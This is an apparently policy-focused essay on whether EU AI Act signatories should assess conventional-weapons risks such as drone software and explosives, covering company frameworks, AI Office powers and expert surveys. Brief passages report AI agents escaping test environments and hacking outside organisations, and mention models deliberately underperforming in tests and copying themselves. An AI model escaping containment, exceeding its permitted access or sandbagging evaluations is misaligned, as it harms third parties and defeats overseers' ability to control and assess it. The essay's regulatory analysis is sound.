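OpenAI gives the most explicit reasons for tracking few risks. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. It tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI set this high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

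Drone software would meet several of these conditions. A causal path from the software to an attack is easy to describe, benchmarks like Drone-Bench can measure the skill, and deaths are irreversible. It is less certain that the risk would count as "net new". OpenAI asks whether the same kind of attacker could have achieved the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. An attack that beginners can manage now but only trained engineers could have managed then would count as net new. Because the date is fixed, the answer doesn't change as ordinary models improve, whereas the comparison in the AI Act gradually becomes harder to satisfy.

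Severity is the main obstacle. A bombing that killed 150 people would be far below the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but three times the figure of 50 in its document for regulators. OpenAI accepts that the two documents may use different definitions. But when it lowered the figure, it added only risks that the Code already names.

Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the "most central measures" against the catastrophes it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy, its research on social effects and separate documents for regulators. In 2025 it also left out highly persuasive models because it thought nobody understood them well enough yet. Google said it chose its areas based on early research into which were most likely to lead to severe harm.

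Few people can evaluate dangerous capabilities well, which is a good reason to concentrate on the worst outcomes. A company that moved half the budget for its biologists to studying pistols could easily make the world less safe. But like the argument from proportionality, this supports doing less work on minor risks, not ignoring them.

Critics doubt that the companies have chosen the right risks to cover. When OpenAI issued the current version of its framework in April 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key areas were "being downgraded and excluded", and added that other laboratories did some of the same things. Safety experts were split. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as models that copy themselves. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with fixed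 categories and no process for finding new threats may be unable to show that it is prepared for them.

The requirement that a risk be measurable or well understood can also keep a risk untracked, because a company has little reason to develop a test for a risk it doesn't track. Carey made a similar prediction, that providers would prefer risks they can model technically. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with its research categories, for which it develops threat models and tests even though the risks don't yet meet all five conditions. The five current research categories include nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy and models' deliberate underperformance in tests. Conventional weapons would fit well as a research category, which would take much less work than a full category.

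The critics have a stronger case on drone software than on printed firearms. The newest models are improving quickly at drone software, and a benchmark for it already exists, so the usual excuse that nobody can measure the risk is no longer valid.

### What outsiders cannot see

None of this proves that a signatory has ignored conventional weapons. The Code requires signatories to describe their search for further systemic risks in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office and not to the public. OpenAI records the results of its assessments in these reports and publishes details in system cards, its public documents on new models. Anthropic may omit material from its published Risk Reports for legal, commercial or safety reasons, but it promises to disclose the existence of each redaction. A company that found its model unusually good at helping beginners with explosives would have a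 strong reason not to publish that finding.

The more often companies publish such analyses, the more strongly a company's silence suggests that it hasn't done one. Suppose half of the signatories with the most advanced models have analysed conventional weapons, and one in ten of those would publish the analysis. A company's silence then lowers the chance that it did the analysis only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). If eight in ten would publish, silence would lower the chance to about 17% (0.1 / 0.6). The lower publication rate is probably closer to the truth, since companies rarely publish lists of risks they have rejected.

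The AI Office is in a much better position, because it can read the Model Reports and compare how different signatories searched.

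## What the AI Office, expert reports and other laws list as weapons risks

Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office when they list candidate risks. So far the Office's public work has mostly followed the Code's four named risks.

### The AI Office's work so far

The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives five examples of large-scale risk: CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Appendix 1.4 of the Code does not name the last of these, so the Commission is evidently willing to mention risks publicly that the appendix does not name, but it did not mention conventional weapons in this press release.

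The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently. The taskforce's meeting on 27 March 2026 covered proposed forecasts for the four named risks and work on manipulation. Shared forecasts would save companies effort, but they would also make the named risks easier to assess than any risk a company identifies itself.

At the next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risks from data on how people use a model after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). CADE's account does not mention weapons, but these methods would suit requests for help with explosives.

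The July meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk from its own models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. It would therefore probably object if a company dropped its safeguards on drone software merely because a rival had none.

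The AI Office's spending shows similar priorities. techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) reported a €9 million tender for technical help with assessing and monitoring systemic risks. The tender had a lot for each of the four named risks, one for "sociotechnical" risks and one for an interface to test AI agents. No lot was for conventional weapons, though a contractor who studies CBRN may well know about explosives too.

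The nearest thing to a mention of conventional weapons is in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study, which does not represent the Commission's position, reviews tests for the four named risks and describes AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. One of the twelve hazards AILuminate covers is "CBRNe", where the "e" stands for explosives. But AILuminate measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous behaviour (many models fail more than 10% of the time), so it is closer to a refusal score than to a measure of uplift.

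Vanschoren's proposal for limiting costs is more useful here. Every model would first take fairly cheap tests, and only the more capable ones, or those meant for high-risk uses, would take expensive tests for particular dangers. For drone software, a signatory could start with ordinary programming benchmarks and run something like Drone-Bench only on models that did well. This would answer much of the complaint that assessing conventional weapons is disproportionate.

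### Routes for bringing conventional weapons in

The AI Office's simplest option is to issue guidance. It could ask signatories to compare their newest model with older ones on tasks involving a few conventional weapons and to record the result, without having to declare that drone software is a systemic risk. Signatories would have to interpret the Code in line with such guidance.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks, which the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists as one of its core tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says an alert needs a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if every member took part. The alert must give reasons and relevant facts, and it allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask for measures.

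An alert must also include the provider's contact details, so the panel probably could not use one to warn about bombs in general. The panel would have to identify a particular model and would need evidence, such as a test result, to do so. The members' listed fields do not include explosives or drone engineering, but they include misuse and "emergent systemic risks", which are broad enough to cover conventional weapons. The panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026 was about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves.

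Requests for information need less evidence. The Commission can send one on its own initiative, and the panel can ask it to send one if a third of the panel's members (20 people) agree. The Commission could ask every provider of a model with systemic risk which conventional weapons it had considered and why it had rejected them. The answers would fill a gap in the Model Reports, since Measure 7.3 does not expressly require a list of rejected candidates.

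People outside the AI Office can also start the process by reporting a suspected infringement through its complaint tool, and people who work with providers can use a separate whistleblower tool. The Code's chairs had recommended such a dedicated channel in their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. An employee who knew that a company had skipped its search for further risks would be a much better source than an outsider reading its public documents.

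The slowest route is to change the Code. Article 56 of the Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating reviews of the Code. If a new version named a conventional weapons risk, signatories could no longer dispute that it was systemic and would have to define tiers for it. But the Code is voluntary, so a company could presumably refuse to sign the new version.

Drafting an entry would also be difficult. An entry for "conventional weapons" would include hunting rifles, and companies would reasonably object. An entry for attacks with explosives or self-guided drones that could kill many people would be easier to defend, but it would leave out most cases of 3D-printed firearms. I expect guidance or a request for information to come first, if anything does.

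### The Commission's powers and the planned investigations

The Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, either to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to source code, the model's parameters and the computers that run it, and its access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

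The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. If nobody on the panel understands flight control, for example, the Commission can recruit someone who does through an open call. Where confidentiality requires it, the Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. This would be useful in tests of weapons knowledge, because good test questions are themselves sensitive, and a provider that saw them could train its model to refuse them.

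These powers partly solve the problem that a signatory has no clear duty to test for risks it has not yet identified. The Commission could run a drone benchmark on a model even if the provider had not listed drones as a risk. A high score would not prove that the risk was systemic, but the provider would then have to explain why it wasn't.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers include requiring a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

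The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

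A fine for leaving out conventional weapons seems unlikely for now, because the law is unclear about which of them pose systemic risks. A company that considered them and gave sensible reasons for rejecting them has a good defence, even if the Commission disagrees. A company that never searched for further systemic risks has a much weaker one, because the search is mandatory. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends.

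The first cases concern hacking by AI agents, not conventional weapons. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

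Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in a speech that the Commission's first requests for information covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Answers on monitoring could easily include information about people who ask for help with bombs, but nothing published suggests that the Commission asked about these people.

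The two companies may escape a penalty because the Act exempts research, though lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers accidents during testing. The exemption would matter much less for conventional weapons uplift, where the usual worry is what customers do with a model already on the market.

### The International AI Safety Report

Outside the AI Office's own work, an obvious place for signatories to look is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report divides risks into three groups, malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

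The report uses "systemic" differently from the EU, to mean broad harms to society from widespread use of AI, such as effects on jobs. It puts deliberate attacks under malicious use. A signatory therefore could not cite the report's categories to argue that bombings fall outside the EU's definition of systemic, since the same argument would exclude cyberattacks.

The chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none covers explosives, firearms or armed drones. A report for governments has to leave a lot out, but the omission is some evidence that the experts thought those risks less urgent or less well studied, though not that they examined the risks and found them small.

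### What 272 experts thought about weapons

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives conventional weapons slightly more coverage. It reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause harm of different sizes over the next five years, first if organisations carried on as usual and then if they took practical steps to reduce the risks.

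The experts rated "weapons & cyberattacks" among the five most severe risks. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with those practical steps, as they did for only four other risks. They considered general-purpose AI developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for addressing the risks.

This supports the view that experts consider AI-assisted weapons a catastrophic danger, but nobody can work out from the average how much of the 10% is due to conventional weapons. The category combines malware, biological weapons, explosives and lethal autonomous weapons. An expert thinking only of an engineered pandemic and another thinking only of drone swarms could give identical ratings.

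The share is probably small, because a catastrophe is defined as at least about a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm to things like democracy. No plausible truck bomb would kill close to a million people. The same scale calls harm "substantial" if it kills 1 to 99 people and "severe" if it kills more than that but fewer than a million, so the worst attacks that a few people could carry out with conventional weapons would mostly fall in these two bands. The legal test that a signatory faces is a significant impact on the Union market, which does not require a catastrophe, so the headline figures don't show whether a risk meets it.

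The probabilities are also hard to take literally. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied figure is lower, but it is probably still higher than many of the same experts would give if asked directly. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. I trust the ranking more than the percentages.

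A rating like this is a good reason to list conventional weapons as a candidate risk under the Code, but it can't show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts rated AI in general, including narrow systems inside weapons, and did not compare new models with old ones. A survey of explosives and drone specialists could get closer to the legal question if they estimated how much a named model would help a beginner, compared with a named older model and a search engine.

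The survey may still have some influence, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel, are among its many co-authors.

### California and China

A signatory can also consult other governments' lists, though they are not binding in the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's document for regulators has much the same thresholds, almost certainly taken from this law.

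A large bomb could exceed the threshold, but the law counts the harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder. The law therefore covers some autonomous weapons but hardly any conventional weapons uplift. If a model taught someone to build a truck bomb that killed 60 people, that would not be a catastrophic risk under the law, but it would be if the model killed them by flying an armed drone into a crowd with nobody supervising it.

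China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, goes further by naming missiles. It warns that models have learned basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists or terrorists could draw on this knowledge to design, make and use such weapons. This is a concern about uplift, and as worded it would include a guided missile with an ordinary explosive warhead.

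The framework is guidance, not law, and does not explain why it lists missiles. Export controls often group missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because missiles can deliver them, which may be why the drafters included them. The list omits firearms and homemade bombs. Still, the Chinese list shows that not all regulators limit weapons risks to CBRN.

The comparison of rules in twenty jurisdictions avoids the problem of choosing weapons altogether, because its test depends on effects.

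### Whether CBRN crowds out other uses

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that debate about the military dangers of large AI models has focused too much on a narrow and hypothetical set of CBRN weapons. They think this has drawn attention away from armed forces' current use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target selection and reconnaissance, where mistakes can already kill civilians. They add that an adversary could use the personal data in commercial models to find and target people, and that limits based on computing power do nothing to prevent this. They propose keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

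There are good reasons to focus on CBRN weapons. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than almost any conventional one, so it makes sense to apply scarce expertise there first. Calling CBRN risks hypothetical has also become less convincing since 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help with CBRN weapons. Work on CBRN does not always take resources away from other risks either, since a team that has learned to run a good uplift study on biology can use most of the same methods for drones.

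Much of what Khlaaf et al. describe is also lawful military use, which a signatory probably does not have to count. Their argument therefore supports rules on military AI more than a fifth named risk in the Code.

But they are right that a familiar label can narrow what people look for, as the gaps in METR's template and in Prandi and colleagues' categories suggest.

Their point about personal data also applies to private attackers. Someone who wants to kill a particular person with a drone needs to know where that person will be and what they look like, and a model that can search the internet may help with both. Tests like Drone-Bench start after this step, because the evaluators supply the photograph and choose the building. A signatory that assesses drone software should therefore also check how much its model helps an attacker find the victim.
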